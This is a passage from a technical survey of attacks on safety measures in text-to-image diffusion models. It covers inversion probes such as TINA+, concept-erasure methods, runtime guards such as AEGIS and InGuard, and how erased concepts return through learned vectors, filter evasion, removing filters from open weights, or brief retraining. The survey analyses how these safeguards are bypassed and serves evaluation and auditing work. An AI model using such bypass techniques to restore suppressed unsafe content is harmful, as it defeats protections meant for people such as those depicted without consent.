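For a clean latent with an energy of 12,000, the expected energy at the point where $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$ is $0.36\times12{,}000+0.64\times16{,}384$, or about 14,800, with a standard deviation of about 156. The network that always predicts zero leaves only the first term, 4,320, which is 67 standard deviations too low. The energy falls along the path when it should rise. Xiang and colleagues saw this fall in the random network, while the energy in ordinary Stable Diffusion rose roughly as expected.

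TINA+ builds the check into the search. It penalises a latent only when its energy is far below the expected value, because even accurate inversion of a trained model doesn't match that value exactly. It also starts from a slightly noised version of the picture instead of the clean one, because the first few backward steps change very little and are numerically fragile. The noisier start makes copying harder for a network that can't remove noise. By itself, it more than halved the false positives for Van Gogh's style, and adding the energy penalty reduced them to zero.

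This is a real improvement, although the test was easy. The developers saw the energy collapse in a random network, wrote a rule to prevent it, and tested the rule on a random network too. The result shows that TINA+ no longer causes this particular collapse.

The check measures only the latent's size, not whether its values are arranged like random noise, and a trained network can apparently hide a picture in noise of the right size. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on dog faces. With deterministic inversion, the model could still reproduce images of churches, bedrooms, human faces and galaxies.

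The noise behind those pictures had almost the same length as the noise behind dogs. Zhu and colleagues report an average distance between two such noise vectors of 607 for dogs and 610 to 612 for the other four kinds of picture. Because the vectors are nearly at right angles, similar distances mean similar lengths, so a check on energy at the end of the path would not have distinguished the churches from the dogs. The noise did differ in direction, and a simple classifier could tell dogs from the rest at least 97% of the time.

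An erased model is much more like the dog model than a random network, because it can still draw thousands of things and has supposedly lost only one. If a model never trained on churches can reproduce one from noise of normal energy, then an erased model that does so may be using only its general ability to draw edges, walls and sky. It is uncertain how far this carries over, because Zhu and colleagues used a smaller model that takes no prompt, and nobody has run TINA+ on it. Still, a model never trained on the concept is the most important control, and the random network doesn't replace it.

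### The corrected rates

On erased models, the check changed most rates only a little.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 82.4% | 86.4% |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 78.9% | 92.4% |
| Nudity | SalUn | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Nudity | STEREO | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 70% | 60% |
| Van Gogh's style | AC | 74% | 72% |
| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 44% | 46% |
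| Tench | ESD | 70% | 64% |
| Tench | Scissorhands | 78% | 80% |
| Tench | STEREO | 72% | 66% |

The nudity rates for TINA and TINA+ are not comparable. TINA's percentages are consistent with a set of 142 pictures, and TINA+'s with a set of 118. On STEREO, TINA's 81.0% and TINA+'s 97.5% both equal about 115 pictures, so the 16.5-point increase may come entirely from the smaller set. Xiang and colleagues don't explain the change, and they still list UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D with their results on the larger set.

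The other rates in this table moved by at most 10 points, which suggests that TINA's earlier successes on erased models mostly did not rely on shrinking. This fits another observation in the TINA+ paper, that the energy penalty stays inactive on unedited Stable Diffusion because the path is already plausible. Unlike the random network, the erased models can turn noise of normal energy into a recognisable picture.

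It is harder to say whether their contribution is knowledge of the concept. Xiang and colleagues tested four objects, each on eight erasure methods. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across those methods. The last column shows how often a classifier recognised the object in Rusanovsky and colleagues' copies from the unedited model.

| Object | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ | Copies from the unedited model |
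|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 4–98% | 78–94% | 96% |
| Garbage truck | 6–100% | 66–90% | 82% |
| Parachute | 6–100% | 80–94% | 96% |
| Tench | 2–100% | 64–82% | 78% |

UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate varies widely between erasure methods, while TINA+'s varies little. For churches, TINA+ succeeds between 90% and 94% of the time against seven of the eight methods. These include Forget-Me-Not, against which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 98% of the time, and Scissorhands, against which it succeeds 4% of the time. TINA+ also comes close to the rates in the last column. Those rates are only a rough guide to how often a classifier would accept a perfect copy, because the two groups prepared their pictures in a similar way but not necessarily with the same results.

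Xiang and colleagues read this as evidence that all these methods cut the link to the text and leave the visual knowledge intact. That may be true, but the numbers would be the same if TINA+ measured a general ability to reproduce pictures that none of the methods damages much. As with the completion probe, the missing control is a model trained without churches. If TINA+ also scored 90% on that model, the rates in the table would not be evidence about erasure, but if it scored 20%, they would be strong evidence that the concept survives.

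Results for faces vary more. After ESD, TINA+ recovered the faces of three celebrities 94% to 98% of the time, about as often as UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D did. After STEREO, all the prompt attacks failed every time, while TINA+ succeeded 94% of the time for Taylor Swift, 64% for Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk. A general copying ability doesn't obviously explain why Swift's face was recovered about twice as often as Musk's, but differences between the pictures might, since each celebrity was tested on one set of 50.

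The results extend to other kinds of model. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image generator built on a transformer instead of a U-Net. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, while TINA+ reproduced 42 of 50. On Flux, Rusanovsky and colleagues got copies of about 34 dB or better after erasure with UCE, again almost exactly what the unedited model gave.

### When the attacker already has the picture

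All these methods need a picture of the concept and only reproduce that picture, so they are of little use to someone who wants forbidden content. In both TINA papers, the target pictures came from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attacker could use that model directly, as with the completion probe.

The recovered noise isn't much use for sharing a picture either. It has as many numbers as the picture's clean latent, so it would be easier to send the picture itself.

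Inversion would be a more serious attack if the noise recovered from one picture of a parachute could produce new pictures of parachutes, for instance with a different prompt. Editing tools do use inverted noise to make variations, but none of the three studies tested whether an erased model can do this with an erased concept. Pham and colleagues' learned vectors are more useful to an attacker in this respect, because they produce new pictures.

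The objection is much weaker when inversion is used for an audit. A developer checking whether an erasure worked already has the weights and can easily collect pictures of parachutes. The test doesn't depend on finding the right words, so an erasure method can't pass it merely by blocking more wordings. This use is also closer to how Rusanovsky and colleagues present their work, since they say they are not proposing an attack.

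For this purpose, the baselines matter more than the success rate. Rusanovsky and colleagues reported results for the unedited model alongside the erased ones, and Xiang and colleagues included the random network, but neither group did both. A good audit would also test unrelated pictures, to see whether a low success rate for parachutes comes from the erasure or from general damage to the model. STEREO, for example, often has the lowest TINA+ rates but also considerably harms unrelated concepts.

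An auditor could also test a copied parachute by adding randomness to the denoising. When Zhu and colleagues did this with their dog model, its copies of human faces gradually turned into dogs, because the output reverted to what the model had learned. If a little added noise produces a slightly different parachute, the model probably retains the concept, but if the canopy dissolves into cloud, the parachute was probably only in the starting noise.

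When TINA failed to bring back Van Gogh's style after STEREO, the copies kept the composition of the paintings but lost the brushwork and strong colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training may have disturbed the model's visual representation of the style as well as its link to the words. The random network makes this more plausible, since it contained no information about Van Gogh, yet TINA reproduced the style with it more often than with the STEREO model.

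## Safeguards that act during denoising

Some safeguards correct or inspect each picture while it forms, instead of changing the model's weights as concept erasure does. They can respond to the emerging picture as well as the prompt, so in principle they could also stop attacks that act during denoising, but their developers have tested them almost entirely against prompt attacks.

### Steering the noise prediction

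Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended the guidance formula. At each step, the model makes an additional noise prediction for a list of unwanted concepts, whose conditioning is $c_S$, and moves the usual blend away from it:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\big)$$

$$\gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)$$

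The method computes $\mu$ separately for each number in the latent. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the unwanted one by more than a small threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. (The printed formula has a maximum where the text describes a cap.)

In the earlier guidance example, the model predicted 0.4 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, which gave a blend of 1.15. Suppose the unwanted concept is a parachute. If the model predicts 0.52 for the parachute and $\mu$ is 1, then $\gamma$ is 0.12 and the blend drops to $0.4+7.5\times(0.1-0.12)=0.25$. If the model predicts 0.3 instead, $\mu$ is zero and the blend stays at 1.15.

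The early steps settle the composition, so delaying the correction keeps the picture closer to the original. The weakest of the method's four settings starts correcting after 15 steps, and the strongest starts immediately.

Schramowski and colleagues also created the I2P prompts and used them to test the method, generating ten pictures per prompt. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39% to 29% at the weakest setting and to 9% at the strongest. Their detectors wrongly flag roughly 9% of pictures, so the true share at the strongest setting may be lower. They also write that users slightly preferred the safer pictures, but the 62% to 64% they cite includes ties.

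The strength of the push is a matter of choice here. A later method, the safe denoiser, derives it from probabilities. As *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, it divides the training pictures into safe and unsafe ones. If $w$ is the probability that the current latent came from an unsafe picture, the model's clean estimate is a weighted average of a safe and an unsafe estimate. Rearranging gives

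$$\hat z_{\text{safe}}=\hat z_0+\frac{w}{1-w}\,\big(\hat z_0-\hat z_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

With $w=0.2$, an ordinary estimate of 0.5 and an unsafe estimate of 0.9, the safe estimate is 0.4. When $w$ is zero, there is no correction, so a harmless picture is unchanged. But *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that computing the exact weight would require comparing the latent with most of the training set at every step. The derivation also assumes that the latent came from the ordinary noising process, so it guarantees nothing for starting noise an attacker has chosen.

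*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that training-free guidance in general ties its control steps too closely together. Its own method makes the intervention depend explicitly on the state of the image.

### Correcting the prompt's vectors

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mainly corrects the conditioning. It starts with a list of unwanted keywords, whose vectors define a set of directions. It leaves out each word of the prompt in turn. If the rest of the prompt moves unusually far from the unwanted directions, the missing word probably brought the prompt close to them, and SAFREE removes the part of the word's vector that lies along them. For example, if the unwanted keyword "parachute" has the vector (1, 0, 0), a word with the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) becomes roughly (0, 0.5, 0.2). SAFREE also sets how many denoising steps use the corrected vectors, and weakens some large-scale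 features of the latent.

Yoon and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five sets of prompts for nudity, and ran Safe Latent Diffusion on the same sets.

| Prompts | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 74.2% | 38.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% |
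| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 47.9% | 28.2% |

SAFREE did better than Safe Latent Diffusion on every set of prompt attacks, and both took about 9.8 seconds per picture. Pham and colleagues attacked Safe Latent Diffusion during denoising and defeated it by training vectors to counteract its steering. SAFREE's evaluation includes no comparable test.

The reported rates also vary between papers. The paper on AEGIS, the defence discussed next, reports nudity in 77% of the pictures made with SAFREE from Ring-A-Bell prompts, whereas Yoon and colleagues reported 11.4%. For MMA-Diffusion prompts, it reports 38%, lower than their figure. A difference in detector strictness alone would normally shift both rates in the same direction, so the prompts or settings must have differed too.

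### How AEGIS finds and corrects attention heads

A keyword list can miss prompts written with the Perception-guided Jailbreak, which might replace a parachute with a giant silk jellyfish carrying a person down from the sky.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a visual synonym attack in *AEGIS*. (The jailbreak comes from a different Huang.) They compared the model's internal activity for these prompts with its activity for harmless and openly unsafe ones. The activity for these prompts resembled that for harmless prompts early in denoising, but moved towards the unsafe pattern during the middle steps.

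AEGIS tries to find the attention heads responsible for this shift. It uses an anchor, a plain prompt for the unwanted content such as "a photo of a parachute", and records what each part of the network produces for it at every step. It then runs 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts and computes how similar each part's output is to its output for the anchor.

A logistic regression learns to distinguish the two groups of prompts using these similarities. A lasso penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, leaving only those for the most informative parts of the network. The developers select the top 5% of layers this way, repeat the analysis for the attention heads in them, and keep roughly a tenth of the heads.

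When someone generates a picture, AEGIS corrects only these heads. Let $v$ be a head's output, $a$ the same head's output for the anchor, and $\hat a$ the anchor output scaled to length 1. The corrected output is

$$v'=v-\alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\hat a,\qquad \omega=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\omega$ is a gate between 0 and 1. In the setting for nudity, $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.01. Take a head with the output (3, 4), which has length 5, and an anchor direction of (1, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.6, so the gate is fully open and the new output is $(3-6\times5,\ 4)=(-27,4)$. An output of (−3, 4) points away from the anchor, so it stays unchanged.

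Huang and colleagues describe the gate as applying gentle corrections in borderline cases, but with $\beta$ at 0.01 it is fully open at any similarity above 0.01, so it works almost like a switch. The choice of heads matters more. When they applied the correction to random heads instead, the attack success rate dropped to almost zero because the pictures were too degraded to contain anything recognisable. A low success rate therefore can't show that a safeguard works unless picture quality is also measured.

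### What AEGIS achieved

The tests used 300 I2P prompts each for nudity and violence, along with prompts from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion (nudity only) and the visual synonym attack. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures before and after adding AEGIS.

| Concept and prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Flux.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P | 45 → 2% | 33 → 2% | 37 → 13% |
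| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 73 → 1% | 31 → 1% | 39 → 7% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 94 → 9% | 82 → 17% | 86 → 48% |
| Nudity, visual synonyms | 98 → 3% | 54 → 2% | 85 → 40% |
| Violence, I2P | 13 → 1% | 12 → 1% | 13 → 8% |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 49 → 3% | 22 → 1% | 86 → 12% |
| Violence, visual synonyms | 65 → 0% | 51 → 4% | 58 → 26% |

The nudity detector also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits, which made up 47% of what it found in the unprotected model's I2P pictures. With these categories and male chests excluded, the number of exposed body parts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still fell from 148 to 5 for I2P and from 181 to 7 for Ring-A-Bell.

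AEGIS had an advantage on visual synonyms because its developers chose the heads using prompts of the same kind, so the other attacks are a fairer test. When the developers trained ESD on such prompts, its failure rate on nudity also fell to zero, from 80%, although its pictures then matched harmless prompts less well. The zero for violence comes from 121 prompts, apparently with one picture each, so the true rate could still be about 2.5%. Another seed might also change the result for a given prompt, as Komaei Koma and colleagues found with erased models.

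CAD, an older method that permanently disables attention heads, does better than AEGIS on some measures. It let through 6% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, compared with 9% for AEGIS, and its ordinary pictures scored slightly better. AEGIS was stronger against visual synonyms, letting through 3% compared with 12% for CAD.

The Flux.1 results are weaker and need more caution. The 86% for violence looks like a copying error, because it matches the nudity figure to two decimal places (86.32%). That figure is 82 of 95 prompts and can't come from the 235 prompts in the violence set. For nudity, 19 of the 20 rates for the five defences tested fit a set of exactly 67 pictures, but the unprotected rates don't, so the rates with and without defences may come from different prompts. Comparing the defences with one another is safer. AEGIS did best, though 48% of Ring-A-Bell attacks still succeeded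 against it, compared with 69% against an ordinary negative prompt.

The safeguard did little harm to ordinary pictures. On 1,000 everyday captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average CLIP score fell from 30.85 to 30.21 with the nudity setting and to 30.66 with the violence setting. Each picture took 3.99 seconds to generate instead of 3.11, an increase of 28%. Safe Latent Diffusion took 4.39 seconds on the same hardware.

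There is much less evidence on harmless pictures that resemble unsafe ones, such as a chef chopping tomatoes. Huang and colleagues used only five prompts for each concept. AEGIS scored higher than the unprotected model on both concepts, but this more likely reflects the small sample than a real improvement.

They also tried an attack designed to evade AEGIS. It adjusts a few vectors at the end of the prompt, so it changes the conditioning and counts as a denoising-time attack. It produced almost no unsafe pictures. However, its objective only rewards low activity in the selected heads and closeness to the original prompt, not unsafe pictures. As the heads' activity fell, the vectors also moved far from the original prompt, so the attack itself may have removed the unsafe content. Running the same vectors without AEGIS would have shown whether this happened.

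Pham and colleagues' learned vectors would be a harder test for AEGIS because they target the concept directly. AEGIS might stop them if they act through the same heads as ordinary words. Starting noise that already contains a picture could be harder to stop, since the model may be able to reproduce the picture without relying much on those heads.

### Erasure confined to the later steps

*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) applies a similar idea about timing to erasure. It changes the model's weights rather than acting at runtime, and it aims most of the change at the later part of denoising.

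One safeguard begins with a closed-form edit that gives the erased word the same keys and values as a neutral token. It then trains a small adapter to reproduce images that the original model starts normally and finishes while steering away from the concept. In a painting of a village at night, this should remove Van Gogh's brushstrokes and keep the village where it was. A late correction can change less when the concept is the composition itself, as with a parachute filling the sky.

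Carter proves that matching keys and values erase a concept perfectly. The proof assumes that the erased word affects only its own vector, but Stable Diffusion's text encoder represents words in context, so "Van Gogh" also affects the vectors of the words that follow. The edit also doesn't affect vectors at right angles to the erased word's vector, such as the learned vector (0, 0, 1) in the earlier example, although the adapter might affect them.

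TRACE reportedly left nudity in 2% of pictures, compared with 15% for ESD. The prompts behind these figures are unclear, because Carter describes I2P as a set of 400 prompts when it has 4,703. None of the paper's four benchmarks includes an attack of either kind.

Some recent work on erasure tests the denoising itself. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* includes a training-free probe of the denoising path, similar to Lu and colleagues' noise probe. On a model with nudity erased, the paper's method resisted the probe about as well as STEREO did.

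### Stopping a picture halfway

A safeguard can also check the unfinished image and stop generation. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) presents this as a third option besides prompt filters and image filters. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reads the U-Net's internal features after a few steps. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a low-compute approximation of the decoder to turn latents from different models into rough images. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) looks for a warning sign in the generator's own signals, without decoding.

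In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind from Alibaba on five recent models, including a version of FLUX.2. (This Wang isn't the one behind PReMA.) The system combines a prompt classifier, a gentler version of SAFREE's vector correction and a detector that checks unfinished pictures.

The detector doesn't look at the noisy latent directly. In a flow-matching model, the current latent $z_s$ and the predicted velocity $v$ give an estimate of the clean latent:

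$$\hat z_0=z_s-s\,v$$

In the earlier Flux example, the latent value was 0.5 at $s=0.5$ and the velocity was −3.0, so the estimate is $0.5+1.5=2.0$, the correct clean value. Real predictions are less exact, but scenes become recognisable within a few steps. The model has already computed the velocity, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation, although running the detector takes some time.

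InGuard checks once, after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps. At that point, its detector was almost as accurate as one that examined finished pictures, with a gap of at most 1.7 points on a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms.

Without safeguards, 44% to 57% of the results on the 10,000 test prompts were safe. With the complete system, the figure was 97.9% to 98.8%, counting refusals as safe. Conventional prompt and image filters did about as well, at 97.0% to 98.8%, but they blocked 9% to 11% of harmless requests. InGuard blocked or noticeably changed only 3% to 5%. Some of that difference may come from the thresholds, which the researchers didn't match.

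The check on the unfinished picture matters because correcting the vectors often fails. Among unsafe requests that the prompt classifier had flagged, InGuard's correction produced a safe picture only 30% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. SAFREE produced one 21% to 58% of the time.

*InGuard* reports no tests against denoising-time attacks and leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work. Its detector should have an advantage over a prompt filter because it examines the emerging picture, whether the content came from the words, a learned vector or an uploaded image. But a single check halfway through denoising can't detect anything that appears later, and an attacker who can inspect the detector could try to fool it, as PReMA did with Stable Diffusion's image filter.

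### Who runs the denoising code

All these runtime safeguards work only if the program that runs the denoising includes them. AEGIS leaves the original weights unchanged, and InGuard attaches its detector to the generation program, so anyone who downloads such a model can run the same weights without the extra code. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse their method to push pictures towards the unwanted content. They also found that the website Lexica was apparently generating pictures without Stable Diffusion's image filter, so operators as well as users may leave a safeguard out.

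On a hosted service, the company runs the code, so the user can't remove the safeguard. Huang and colleagues designed AEGIS for this situation. They assume an attacker may know the model's weights but still has to generate the picture through the protected system.

TRACE differs because a developer can distribute its changes with the model. Carter notes that the developer can keep the adapter separate, so that it can be switched on and off, or merge it into the weights. Only the merged version protects a downloaded copy, and even then the user can retrain the model or supply a learned vector to get around the protection.

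Hosted systems still have to handle inputs other than text. Chen and colleagues' altered paintings reach a service as ordinary uploads, so they would be a realistic test for both AEGIS and InGuard. If the image-prompt adapter's attention layers bypassed the heads that AEGIS corrects, AEGIS would miss the unsafe content, but InGuard's detector might still detect it in the unfinished picture.

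## Who has the access these attacks need

An attacker's access to a model determines which attacks are possible. It also affects whether an attack is worth the effort, since someone who can alter attention weights often has an easier way to get the same picture.

### Three levels of access

Users have the least access when a service offers only a text box, where they type a prompt and get back a picture or a refusal. Users have more access when the service also accepts pictures, random seeds or strength controls, such as how closely the result should follow an uploaded painting. Users who download the weights and the code that runs them have the most access.

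Some attacks need much more access to prepare than to use, so the table lists the two separately.

| Least access needed to use it | Attack or probe | What it takes to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Text box | SneakyPrompt, Perception-guided Jailbreak, PromptTune, JANUS, MIND | A language model, a text encoder or repeated queries |
| Text box | Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder |
| Text box | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | The erased model's weights (P4D also needs an unprotected model) |
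| Text box | Repeated tries with new seeds | Nothing |
| Image upload | Altered image prompts | A copy of the image encoder |
| Image upload | PReMA, RECALL | The target model's weights |
| Image upload | Inpainting probe | A picture of the concept |
| Weights and code | EvilPrompt, noise probe | Nothing more |
| Weights and code | Learned vectors | A few example pictures |
| Weights and code | ReFlux | Training an adapter |
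| Weights and code | Inversion | A finished picture of the concept |
| Weights and code | Completion probe | The unedited model |

Researchers disagree about whether P4D is a black-box or white-box attack because they don't always separate the search for a prompt from its use. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among black-box attacks, which rely only on queries and visible responses. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) calls it white-box, meaning it uses the model's internals. The search is white-box, but using the finished prompt doesn't require that access. Chin and colleagues found that many of their prompts also worked on Midjourney, whose weights they didn't have.

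*ACE* (2025), which introduced the ACE erasure method, gives a harmless example of the middle level of access. After a developer has erased Pikachu from a model, a user can still upload a picture of Pikachu and ask the model to add sunglasses. The instruction doesn't name the character, so an erasure tied to the name doesn't block the edit.

A seed control lets a user repeat a starting noise that happened to work. It doesn't let the user enter the noise that inversion recovers, because that noise consists of 16,384 numbers and a seed is a single whole number.

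EvilPrompt belongs at the highest level, although its developers place it lower. In *Unveiling the Risk of Unsafe Image Generation in Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang and colleagues assume an attacker with access to "the standard inference interface". But their method attaches code to the denoising network's cross-attention layers and changes the weights there, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. They also assume that the attacker can't see inside the image filter, yet the formula for the attack's goal contains the filter's concept vectors and thresholds. (The search they describe needs only the filter's verdict.)

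### Why attack a filter that the user can remove?

Anyone who can change attention weights in Stable Diffusion is already running the program that contains the image filter. Because the code and weights are public, "it is easy to disable the filter", as Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023. Without the filter, every image gets through with its content intact. An attacker therefore has no reason to use EvilPrompt, which takes more work, weakens the content the attacker wants, and still fails on some prompts.

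Much the same applies to attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that have had concepts erased, because the original model is public too. Someone who wants an image of a parachute can generate it with the original, without learning a vector or training an adapter to get it from the erased copy.

I see no good answer to this objection for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter in the published tests. Attention control would matter if one party controlled the denoising and another controlled the filter. For example, a website might let users adjust attention weights but check every finished picture on its own server. Users couldn't remove that filter, so they would have a reason to use an attack that got past it. Zhuang and colleagues did not test such a setup.

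A licence can require a filter even when the software can't enforce one. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, anyone using the model must filter its pictures or review them manually, and the company may check known operators at random. This gives businesses a reason to keep the filter, but it can't stop someone from removing it at home.

### What developers promise about released weights

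The objection is weaker for concept erasure, because its developers intended it to work even when users have the weights. Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a way to make a model's weights "safe to distribute". Learned vectors, ReFlux and the noise probe test that claim. If someone can get an erased model to draw parachutes by changing its inputs or its denoising, the developer has released a model that can still draw them.

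This matters most when the public has never had the unsuppressed version. Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filtered sexual material out of the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then trained the models further to suppress certain concepts. The main aim was to prevent sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Users can't get a version of FLUX.2 without these measures, so an attack that restored a suppressed concept would give them a new capability.

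The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its five open models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts, some with pictures. Human labellers found less than a tenth as many failures in the FLUX.2 models as in other popular open models. The additional training had cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

These tests cover the first two levels of access. Black Forest Labs says the evaluation couldn't directly measure the effect of retraining a model or adding an adapter, though the company expects the suppression to be harder to get around than in other models. The listed attacks also don't include learned vectors or changes to the denoising. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't replace the missing tests, because its developers hadn't filtered the training data in the same way, and the model may have learned more about the concepts that researchers later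 erased.

### Relearning a concept from a few pictures

A person who has the weights can also change them. Polowczyk and colleagues used a method called MemoRa to test how easily a model relearns an erased concept. MemoRa runs inversion on a few pictures of the concept, blends the resulting latents to make more training examples, and trains a small adapter on them. Training takes about 15 minutes. After that, the model makes a picture in about six seconds, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk needs 5 to 12 minutes for each picture of a parachute.

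They measured success with a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{after relearning}-\text{after erasure}}{\text{original}-\text{after erasure}}$$

Each term is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognises the concept. If erasure reduces the share for parachutes from 100% to 6% and relearning raises it to 82%, the recovery is (82 − 6)/(100 − 6), or 80.9%. This matches the published score for ESD.

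| Erasure method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 91.7% | 75.0% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| SalUn | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% | 7.9% |
| ESD | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
| SPM | 64.9% | 75.0% | 20.8% | 57.8% |
| EraseDiff | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| Scissorhands | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As with ReFlux, the adapter might have taught the model a concept it had lost. Polowczyk and colleagues checked this by training on nude pictures of one sex, and features of the other sex also returned. The method also failed on Scissorhands, where it should have worked if a few pictures were enough to teach any model what a parachute looks like.

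But Scissorhands had damaged the model badly, which may also have made relearning harder. The version with nudity erased had an FID (a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better) of 129, compared with 17 for the original model. AdvUnlearn scored 19, so general damage can't explain its resistance.

Polowczyk and colleagues think AdvUnlearn overwrites the concept, while ESD only breaks the link between the concept and its name. Another explanation is that AdvUnlearn mainly changes the text encoder, whereas MemoRa's adapter changes the denoising network. The network might still be able to generate a parachute but no longer get a usable text embedding for one. TINA's high success rate against AdvUnlearn is consistent with this, though evidence from inversion has its own problems.

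*Erased or Dormant?* also reports that suppressed concepts return quickly with very little computing power. Interfering with the denoising is therefore only one of several ways that someone with the weights can recover these concepts with little computation. Its advantage is that it can test a model without retraining it, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Losing safety through harmless training

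Users often retrain models for ordinary reasons, such as adding a drawing style or support for another language. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can accidentally undo safety measures. They trained eleven safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on harmless data and used automatic detectors to compare their responses to harmful prompts before and after. The training sets had between 1,000 and 50,000 examples and included everyday photographs with captions, captions in four other languages, and artistic and medical images.

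SPQR stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, which the benchmark combines into a single score. The robustness part is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the harmfulness score after the extra training minus the score before it. An $R$ of 0.5 means no change, and a lower value means the model became less safe.

Four of the eleven models scored below 0.5 after training on everyday photographs, and six did after training on other languages. The results also depend on how much of the model the training changes. When Alam and colleagues trained only small adapters on the everyday photographs, just two models fell below 0.5.

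The scores are easy to misread as percentages. Rearranging the formula gives the percentage-point change each score implies. The second column comes from the paper's separate safety score.

| Erasure method | Harmful before | $R$, everyday photographs | Implied change | $R$, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 11.6% | 0.149 | +1.7 | 0.259 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6% | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.138 |
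| STEREO | 0.8% | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.340 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4% | 0.477 | +0.1 | 0.464 |
| MACE | 0.4% | 0.657 | −0.6 | 0.756 |
| ESD | 6.4% | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.291 |
| SPM | 8.0% | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.363 |
| SalUn | 0.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 | 0.550 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 | 0.502 |
| UCE | 7.4% | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.571 |
| RECE | 6.2% | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.740 |

If the formula is right, the worst result here is a rise of less than two percentage points, and seven of the eleven models became safer. The lowest score in the main tests, 0.011 for AdvUnlearn on Ring-A-Bell's prompts, corresponds to a rise of only 4.5 points. Such small rises are hard to reconcile with the "safety collapse" that Alam and colleagues describe.

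The reported scores may not come from this formula. SalUn's score implies a fall of 1.0 point from 0.2%, which is impossible if both columns use the same prompts, and MACE's score has the same problem. Measuring harmfulness from 0 to 1 instead doesn't help, since $R$ would then have to lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The scores probably show which models became less safe, but not by how much.

A model that resists one kind of retraining may still be vulnerable to another. AdvUnlearn, for example, resisted MemoRa well but has some of the lowest scores in SPQR. Repairs to its altered text encoder during the additional training can't fully explain those scores, because it scored just as badly when Alam and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers.

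### Closed services and misuse

Wen and colleagues say that attacks that need a model's parameters or gradients are hard to use on closed commercial services. Yang and colleagues, who developed MIND, say the same of methods that optimise text and latents together. The tests of EvilPrompt, ReFlux, learned vectors, the noise probe and TINA all used models with public weights.

Recent attacks on closed models use ordinary inputs instead. In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked four commercial models using only prompts. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) describes attacking image-editing models by putting the instruction in the uploaded picture rather than the text, also without access to the weights.

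The altered paintings from Chen and colleagues come closest to a denoising-time attack on a live service, because uploading one changes the conditioning. The team reports success on two live services, but one was a public demo of the virtual fitting room they had already tested on their own computers, so success there is weak evidence about closed commercial models.

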